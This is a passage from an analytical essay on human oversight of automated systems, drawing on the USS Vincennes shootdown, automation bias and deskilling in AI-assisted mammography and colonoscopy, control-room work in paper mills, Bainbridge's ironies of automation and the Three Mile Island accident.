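The U.S. Department of Defense investigation found that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, reasoning that two aircraft never shared the number 4131. But the crew could still call up 4474, the airliner's old number, which now belonged to a friendly aircraft. One operator did so for five seconds, about two minutes before the ship fired its missiles. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and several of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 or 450 knots, though its recorded speed was about 380. However, the friendly aircraft was above 11,000 feet when the operator looked, which does not match the 7,800 feet that people remembered.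 The tapes did not preserve what the captain and his closest advisers had selected on their consoles, so nobody can establish whether any of them looked up the old number.

### Expectation and stress

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark with missiles, and Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle in April 1988. F-14s had recently moved there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

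Conditions in the ship's combat center also made it hard to check anything. One of the two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment to the deck. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. The petty officer was afraid that his seniors would forget the aircraft, so he reported on it at every gap in the conversation on the ship's internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting.

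Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already believed was happening. They called this "scenario fulfillment." In the data/frame model, this means the F-14 frame determined how he read the numbers. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it afterward and could not test it against a crew that had the same screens without the gunfire.

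The failure also spread because the officers trusted one another. Captain Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the airliner's altitude available on the console in front of him and did not check it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told investigators, meaning colleagues he had always found reliable. Rogers in turn relied on what the adviser told him. He had moved this officer, his best in air warfare, into the advisory post, and the less experienced man who replaced him provided little independent check.

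One officer on Vincennes saw the altitude slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers that this might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members read the civilian code and concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, and others remembered people shouting about one. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it near his ship and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and he turned his attention elsewhere. His crew had an easier task, since they were not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for them, but their judgment shows that the information needed to doubt the F-14 label was available at the time.

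### How much the display mattered

When early findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators, not the Aegis system. Fogarty's investigation found that the system had worked as designed, but his final recommendations still included changing it so that crews could show altitude on the large screens and the area searched for transponder replies would follow the selected aircraft.

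Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal." Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single fact would have settled the matter. He pointed out that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

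Crowe may be right about this, but he was not a neutral judge. He had given the public the first account of the shootdown, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his errors, including his claims that the plane was diving and outside its corridor. The military was also investigating its own conduct, and it found no one negligent.

The altitude display probably made one important mistake easier to make and harder for anyone else to catch. But a better display would not have given Rogers more time or changed the decisions that put the airliner near a gun battle. According to the investigation, Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, and the control tower let the flight leave without a warning. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, treats the disaster as a failure of control in a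 complex military system, which seems a better description than operator error or a bad screen.

### When silence means something

Rogers also relied on things that had not happened. He counted the aircraft's failure to answer warnings as evidence of a threat. The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, which he thought was compatible with a threat because an F-14 can fly with its radar off.

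The aircraft's failure to answer was weak evidence that it was hostile. Five of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency, and a briefing for newly arrived ships had said that commercial aircraft would not reply on it. Others went out on the civilian distress frequency, but the investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to be listening. Even if he was listening, he might not have known that "unidentified aircraft" meant him. The crew had little experience to correct their expectations, because American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges over the previous month, only 2 of them to commercial aircraft.

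The American commander who doubted the missile report in 1991, also on an Aegis cruiser, had a much better reason to draw a conclusion from silence. If the report of an Exocet, a French-made anti-ship missile, had been true, several ships nearby would have warned the others at once.

A lack of reports is evidence that nothing happened only if someone was in a position to notice the event, would have reported it and had a working connection. These conditions often fail. USS Montgomery was about five miles from Vincennes and never picked up the airliner on radar, so its silence would not have been evidence that the sky was empty. Vincennes's data link was off for 28 seconds during the approach. A commander who saw no messages in that interval could have wrongly assumed that the link was working and no one had anything to report.

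Even an expert who knows what should have happened can miss this kind of cue when someone else processes the information first. Ships report what they detect, but they don't send a message every few seconds to say there is still no missile. If an assistant had searched the radio traffic in 1991 for messages about missiles and passed them to the commander, he would have received only the false report. To notice what was missing, he had to know which ships were nearby and what they normally did. A summary could preserve some of this by listing who was in range, whether their links were working and when each had last reported, but only if someone thought to include those details.

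### The Navy's work on better displays

After the investigation, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy also began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS.

*Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 1993), a guide for system designers, uses Vincennes as its example of an uninformative interface. It also describes a redesign for Aegis cruisers that started from the decisions officers had faced in difficult incidents. One new screen showed the trend in a contact's altitude, and another the trend in its range. With these screens, an officer can see that a contact is climbing without having to remember its last altitude, and is less likely to confuse altitude with range.

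The TADMUS researchers built a prototype that showed a contact's history and set out evidence for and against treating it as a threat. They tested it in simulated engagements with eight teams of experienced officers, who used their usual equipment with or without the prototype. With the prototype, teams spent less time asking each other to clarify what was happening, confidently identified the important contacts sooner, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

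This result is encouraging, but eight teams is a small sample, and no simulation fully reproduces a gun battle. More defensive action is also an improvement only when the contact is hostile. For a crew in the Vincennes's position, a more relevant measure would be how often the display led them to hold fire on an airliner they had already labeled an F-14.

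## Doctors reading mammograms and colonoscopies with AI help

Nobody ran a blind test of Riley's hunch with recorded radar contacts, but researchers can run that kind of test on radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. Hospitals keep their mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and eventually learn which women had cancer. A researcher can therefore show the same images to many radiologists and count their false alarms as well as their successes. Many radiologists now work with AI, so researchers can also measure how its advice affects their judgment.

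### Half a second with a mammogram

Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies how people search for things, told WBUR (2016) that radiologists often describe knowing that an image is bad as soon as they see it. He had heard the same from airport screeners and people who examine satellite photographs. His colleague Karla Evans wanted to know whether these first impressions were accurate.

*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with 49 breast radiologists. On average, they had practiced for 15 to 20 years and had read more than 7,000 cases in the past year. Each image appeared for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate glances, and the radiologist then rated how abnormal it looked on a scale from 0 to 100. In most of the experiments, the radiologist also clicked on a blank outline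 of the breast to mark the most likely place for an abnormality. The researchers chose subtle cancers and left out the bright specks of calcium that are easy to spot.

They scored the answers with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the hit rate H (how often people call abnormal images abnormal) with the false-alarm rate F (how often they call normal images abnormal). The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who is guessing has equal rates and scores 0. Radiologists who saw a single breast scored 1.16, about the same as judging 72 percent of the abnormal images and 72 percent of the normal ones correctly. But when they clicked on a location, they did no better than chance.

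Radiologists could also tell, less reliably, when a healthy-looking breast belonged to a woman with cancer in the other one. They scored 0.59 on this task, equivalent to about 62 percent correct. In another experiment, they saw only small squares cut from the mammograms, each covering about an eighth of a breast. They did slightly better than chance even on squares that did not contain the cancer, whichever breast the square came from.

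The radiologists seem to have learned what the fine texture of breast tissue looks like in a woman with cancer, without being able to point to it. When Evans's team blurred the mammograms so that only coarse shapes remained, the radiologists' score dropped to 0.26. When the team removed the coarse shapes and kept the fine detail, the score was 0.97, about the same as for intact images. The radiologists were not just catching a lucky glimpse of a tumor, or relying on a difference between the two breasts, since they could do the task with only one. Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer, but their ratings had almost no relationship to how dense other radiologists judged the images to be.

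Untrained people who tried the task in an earlier study by Evans could not do it at all. Her radiologists had the long practice that Kahneman and Klein require, on images that contain a regular pattern. They also needed the image itself, because a written report that there is no mass in the left breast could be accurate and still leave out the texture, as would a list of suspicious spots.

The pattern may even appear before the tumor does. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, flashed 200 mammograms at 23 radiologists. Some came from women who had no visible sign of cancer at the time but later developed it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the typical radiologist scored about 0.81 for visible cancers and about 0.56 for these earlier images. The signal in the earlier images was very weak,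 but 20 of the 23 scored above 0.5.

### How far to trust the first impression

A single radiologist's bad feeling about a single image is less reliable than these averages suggest. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, had 39 readers rate the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart. They measured how well each reader's two sets of ratings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.75 counts as good. No reader reached 0.75, and only 13 reached 0.6. Agreement between different readers was lower, at 0.31.

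A person can do better than chance overall while picking up the signal in different images each time, and that may have happened here. Gandomkar's team particularly warned against treating the lack of a bad feeling as evidence that a mammogram is normal. They had also found in earlier work that the radiologists who did best at a glance were not necessarily the best at reading mammograms in the ordinary way.

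The experiments also included far more cancer than a screening clinic sees. In most of them, at least half of the images came from women with cancer, compared with about 3 in 1,000 women in ordinary screening. If a radiologist in a clinic correctly judged 72 percent of the women with cancer and 72 percent of those without it, then among 1,000 women she would flag about two of the three with cancer and about 280 of the others. Studies of baggage screening have found that people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so she could miss more cancers than this.

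Evans and her colleagues did not propose diagnosing anyone from a first impression, which is more useful as a reason to look again, like a nurse's unease. It may also contain information that careful reading does not add. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent improvement when radiologists could look at the images for as long as they liked. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) concludes that a glance provides evidence that both people and software miss in a detailed inspection. Similarly, in the Dutch study of surgical patients, nurses' worry improved predictions that already included the vital signs.

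### The gorilla in the lung scan

Trafton Drew and colleagues, including Wolfe, published a much less flattering result in 2013. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each scan was a stack of images that the radiologist scrolled through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

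Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 looked straight at it. Experience helped a little. None of the untrained volunteers given the same task saw the gorilla, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, and the radiologists were also much better at finding the nodules.

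Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. A difference in tasks may explain why these radiologists missed the gorilla when those in the half-second studies detected abnormalities they could not locate. Evans's radiologists had to decide whether anything was wrong, and they knew that many of the images would be abnormal. Drew's radiologists were looking for small bright dots, and the gorilla was dark. In laboratory studies, people attending to light objects often miss a dark one, and vice versa, so the radiologists' skill at filtering out everything that was not a nodule may have made them more likely to miss the gorilla.

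A gorilla is also a strange test of medical expertise, because radiologists don't learn to look for one and it doesn't affect a patient's health. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers on the subject and concluded that most did not clearly show inattentional blindness. A doctor who overlooks a second tumor, for example, might have half expected one but stopped searching too soon. They also found it unclear whether medical expertise makes people more or less likely to notice the unexpected. Outside medicine, 58 percent of police trainees and a third of experienced officers missed a gun lying on the dashboard in a simulated traffic stop.

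Hults and colleagues describe a more realistic study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists who read the scans in the routine way missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists who read the same scans with instructions to look for that type of lesion found at least one in about 55 of the 60 patients, on average, and the instructions made most of the difference.

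Radiologists told what to look for will find more of it but may see less of everything else. Hults and colleagues suggest having another person review the same material with a different goal. If attention is as limited as these studies suggest, this would work better than telling one person to count nodules and also watch for the unexpected.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

AI advice also affects where a doctor looks and what the doctor expects to find. A doctor using the software can find more than they would alone. Using it can also make the doctor worse on cases the software gets wrong, or worse on days when it is off. All three effects can occur with the same doctor and software, so a study that measures one does not show whether the others occur.

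Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how wrong AI advice affects radiologists' readings. They had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as an AI's but chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

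| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct advice, experience made almost no difference to accuracy. With wrong advice, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the supposed AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

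All of the radiologists could see the mammogram and could have ignored the suggestion. Accepting a machine's output despite available evidence against it is called automation bias, and it means that showing an expert the raw image does not ensure an independent judgment. The radiologists' results on the correct suggestions might also have badly misled anyone trying to judge their skill, because beginners did as well as veterans on those cases.

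The size of the effect is less certain. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists would have done without one. Some of the gap may come from the difficulty of the 12 cases. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than deciding whether a woman needs further examination. Radiologists may be more careful when the patient is real, and they would presumably soon lose some trust in a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time.

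In a newer eye-tracking study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical radiologist's cancer detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists were less likely to look directly at the cancer, and they spent less time looking. Many of Drew's radiologists had looked at the gorilla without seeing it, but some of the drop here seems to have happened because the radiologists had less reason to look in the first place.

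Experts can also trust a machine too little. Older detection software marked suspicious spots, and because very few women in screening have cancer, nearly all of the marks were false alarms. Evans and colleagues note that radiologists got used to dismissing them, including the correct ones. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Both groups were probably responding sensibly to how the machine usually behaved, and were then wrong about the exceptions.

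### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence in favor of AI help comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden's national screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

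In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also had the AI's help in detecting cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

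ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in two earlier interim analyses, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do and screening detected 29 percent more cancers. The higher detection rate was not necessarily an improvement, because some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever harm anyone, and radiologists could still have been missing dangerous ones that the software had scored as low risk.

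The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The AI group's interval cancers also included fewer large tumors and fewer of the more aggressive types.

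ecancer and other outlets presented this as a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers. That goes a little too far. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 cancers against 93, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The researchers designed the trial to find out whether AI-supported reading was no worse than the ordinary method, and on that question the answer is clear. Catching more cancers with no more false alarms and far less reading is a large gain.

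MASAI is consistent with Dratsch's experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist working alone finds 75 of every 100 cancers. Software marks 85 of the 100, and with its help she finds 78 of those. She would have found 10 of the other 15 by herself, but because the software has reassured her, she now finds only 5. She finds 83 in total, which is 8 more than she found alone, even though she catches half as many of the cancers the software misses. A trial that counts cancers will correctly favor the software, but the people running the program will learn very little from it about how well she can act as a check on the software.

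The trial puts an upper limit on how much harm the AI's reassurance can have done in Sweden. If radiologists had missed many cancers that the AI scored as low risk, the number of interval cancers would have gone up. A similar check would be hard to arrange where nobody eventually learns which cases the reader missed.

Gommers and colleagues compared two complete ways of organizing screening, so their results do not separate the benefit of the AI's help in spotting cancers from the benefit of giving the riskiest mammograms a second reader. The AI changed how much attention each mammogram got, but at least one radiologist read each mammogram in both groups, so radiologists never had to judge a woman's risk from a score or summary alone.

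### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The radiologists in MASAI had AI help throughout the work the AI was meant to improve. A study of colonoscopy in Poland examined what happens to doctors' skill without that help.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them on the spot. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software watches the same video and marks possible polyps on the screen. Pooled results from 20 randomized trials suggest that the software raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

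*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. Afterward, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

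The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward, on days without it. At the lower rate, about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found an adenoma left without one being found. Chance could explain some of the drop but probably not all of it, since the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

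The detection rate was 25.3 percent on days when the software was on and 22.4 percent on other days. Even with the software on, the rate was no better than the 28.4 percent the doctors had managed before they had any AI, and possibly a little worse. Budzyń and colleagues point out that many of the trials in favor of the software may overstate its benefit in the same way. If the doctors in a trial switch between working with AI and without it, and their unaided work gets worse, the software is being compared with worse work than they did before they had it.

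### Other explanations for the drop

The centers became much busier at the same time. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second three, because Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022 and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors doing nearly twice as many examinations may hurry, and an endoscopist who withdraws the camera faster sees less. The researchers could not rule this out because they had no record of how long the doctors took, which seems to me the most serious problem with the study.

 

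The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients. Patients from a waiting list may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

The rates fell most at the two centers where they had been highest, in one case from 39.7 percent to about 28 percent. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. They had no comparison group of centers that went without AI over the same winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, was among those who cautioned against blaming the software alone, in Science Media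 Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

The doctors also found just as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. They may have been missing mostly smaller growths, but advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study could have failed to detect a real decline.

If the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have become less ready to search for polyps. "Deskilling", the decline of an ability through lack of unaided practice, may then be the wrong word. These doctors had decades of experience and were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so it seems unlikely that they forgot in three months what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they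 had AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected its support.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

A change in stance should wear off once the software is permanently removed, and a Norwegian trial offers some support for this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

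The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then to 36.3 percent. Neither group did significantly worse afterward than before. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, it was not clear that the less experienced group had kept its gains.

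This is the most direct challenge so far to the Polish result, but the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. A count of larger polyps could miss a decline in finding small ones. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error also allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

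Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study as direct evidence that clinicians do worse without AI after getting used to it. The evidence so far makes a short-term drop in unaided detection plausible but does not prove a lasting loss of skill.

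The Polish doctors had all learned to find polyps long before they had software to help them. Doctors now in training may never work for long without it, and the little evidence about them is fairly encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records instead of assigning trainees at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

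## Plant operators moved from the machinery to the control room

A radiologist with AI help can still look at the mammogram. But when paper mills, refineries and power stations installed computer control, many operators lost direct contact with the process. They moved to a separate room and learned what was happening from instruments.

### Judging paper by touch and sound

Some of the older way of working survives at Frogmore Mill in Hertfordshire, England, where Krebs watched papermakers run a machine built in 1902 (*Memories of a Dying Industry*, 2017). They reached between hot drying cylinders to feel how damp the paper was, and listened to the vacuum that draws water out of the pulp, because it gets louder when the pulp is wetter. Test instruments existed, but one papermaker said the mill could make 10 to 15 tons of rubbish before a result came back.

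The papermakers also used one sense to check another. They watched the line where wet pulp stops looking glossy because enough water has drained out of it. The line moves when the paper gets heavier or when the fibers start holding more water. The two changes look the same, so the papermakers told them apart by sound.

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied what happened to this kind of skill at three pulp mills that were switching to computer control. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes one mill's carpeted control room, with swivel chairs and screens set in polished oak cabinets. Workers who had judged pulp by its feel and smell now had to judge it from numbers on those screens.

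She called the older ability action-centered skill. People learned it by watching, imitating and doing, used it on the spot, and could rarely explain it. The new work needed what she called intellective skill, which combines abstraction, explicit inference and step-by-step reasoning. An operator holding a handful of pulp can feel that it is too wet. At a screen, the same operator has to know which number stands for wetness, work out what could have changed it, and decide which control to adjust.

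At first, many operators did not trust the numbers. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* collects passages from the book in which workers say they felt they could no longer see or touch their work. One asked, "What does that number actually mean?" *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a 1988 review of the book in Management Today, describes how operators tried to get back in touch. They used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they used to walk, and they trained themselves to picture what the symbols stood for. An engineer explained that a dash on the screen had to call to mind a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

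Their distrust was partly reasonable. In an earlier paper mostly about offices, *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, Zuboff (1981) points out that people find it hard to challenge data when they don't know how the system produced it and have no experience of their own to compare it with. The nurse who doubted the blood sugar strips had both that knowledge and that experience.

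Some operators gained a good deal from the screens. At one mill, they replaced their guesses about the cost of the process with actual figures. Once operators learned what the data referred to, many used it to find trends and relationships between parts of the plant, which nobody could have felt by hand. Zuboff thought that intellective skill could become tacit with practice, so that an operator would again recognize a situation without reasoning it out.

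Zuboff's evidence comes from interviews and observation, and she did not measure whether operators detected faults sooner or later than before. Burton-Jones found that 153 of the 186 articles citing her book in leading information systems journals did so only in passing, and noted that nobody had directly tested its theory. Perby (1995), who also studied automated pulp production, disputed part of the theory, arguing that control-room skill grows out of manual work and that the difficulties Zuboff saw were typical only of the period just after the change.

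Two stories in Krebs's study suggest why manual experience might matter. Steve Fuller, a British papermaker, went to South Africa to help start up a large newsprint machine with the latest controls. He had trained on old machines and had seen this one being built, so he knew where nearly every pump and motor was, and he enjoyed using the new instruments. A different crew had trained only on a computer before starting up a new machine. One night their screen showed a thin spot developing in the paper. An experienced papermaker would have recognized the cause as a ridge in the wire, the moving mesh on which the paper forms, but the crew didn't recognize it or go to look. They waited until someone on the day shift shut the machine down and changed the mesh.

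The second story comes from another papermaker, Jim Patterson, who had reason to think well of the old skills, and Krebs had no independent record of it. If the story is accurate, the fault was visible on the screen, but the crew lacked the experience to know what it meant, much like the trainee nurse who saw the baby's temperature fall.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued that automation would make this problem worse over time. She describes designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to leave them as little as possible to do. But designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which may be an arbitrary set of tasks with little support. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system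 and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skill in controlling the process by hand. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

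Bainbridge thought the knowledge needed to diagnose the fault would fade as well. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack them.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who controlled plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for that and must act on very little information.

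Operators still have to monitor the plant. Bainbridge cites laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms stop working. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Zuboff found the same practice at the most advanced mill she studied, where managers told operators to keep written logs even though the computer already recorded the same information.

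Her last premise is that a company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster and better than a person, taking more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. It is not clear why a company that did not trust human judgment to make these decisions should trust it to approve them. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives people a task that only someone running the process can do. The most reliable systems may then need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

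Some of the premises have more support than others. The colonoscopy studies, for example, leave it uncertain how quickly skill fades. The last premise also depends on the task. An operator can't follow a thousand small decisions about a furnace, but can still see that the furnace is too hot. Checking a result is sometimes much easier than producing it, and then a person can supervise a faster, more accurate machine.

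She suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a system that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

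### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The operators Bainbridge describes get too little practice. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were also looking at an indicator that measured the wrong thing.

Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor shut down. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as it was supposed to. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping through it.

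The control room had an indicator light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed.

In normal operation this makes no difference, because the valve follows the signal and the light is right almost every time. Operators therefore have good reason to trust it. The signal and the valve's position differ only when the valve fails, which is when operators most need the light. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier, but the light could not detect a stuck valve. A switch on the valve itself, or a flow meter in the pipe behind it, could have.

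A similar confusion arose within the first fifteen seconds. An operator saw that the emergency pumps were running, but closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators. He missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed, one of which was behind a maintenance tag.

The operators had evidence that the relief valve was open. BTW Media, a trade site, lists an unusually hot drain pipe, falling pressure, rising radiation in the containment building and water collecting at its bottom. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so a hot pipe did not seem to mean much. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

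Another instrument reinforced the mistake. The operators judged how full the cooling system was from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. No instrument directly measured the water level around the reactor core.

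The valve stayed open for about two hours and twenty-two minutes, until operators closed a backup valve in the same pipe. Many accounts credit a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, which would make him like the newcomers who spotted the problem in the process-control emergencies Klein's team cited. By the time the backup valve was closed, the top of the core was out of the water and the fuel was starting to be damaged. Most of the damage came over the next hour or so, because the operators were still holding back the emergency water supply.

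The valve light does not fully explain the accident. The President's Commission found that the operators' training was deficient and that their actions turned a minor incident into a serious one. They had never been specifically trained in the dangers of water boiling in the core. Still, an operator could have read the light correctly and been wrong about the valve, whereas on USS Vincennes the correct altitude was available on an officer's console.

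### How nuclear operators make monitoring possible

Operators who know that instruments can mislead them have developed ways to cope. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns observed operators during normal operation at two nuclear plants with different kinds of control room (*There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant Than Meets the Eye*, 2000).

Mumaw's team found that the operators' difficulty was picking out the few changes that mattered among many. In a plant with thousands of components, some are always under repair or test, some sensors are faulty, and alarms go off for expected reasons. This is closer to the opposite of the problem Bainbridge had described, of someone trying to stay awake while nothing happened.

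Control room operators needed to know what was going on in the plant beyond what the display showed. At the start of a shift, they learned which equipment was out of service and which tests would take place, because an alarm that was routine during a pump test could indicate a problem on any other day. They also kept track of sensors known to read wrongly, so that they could discount those readings and check others.

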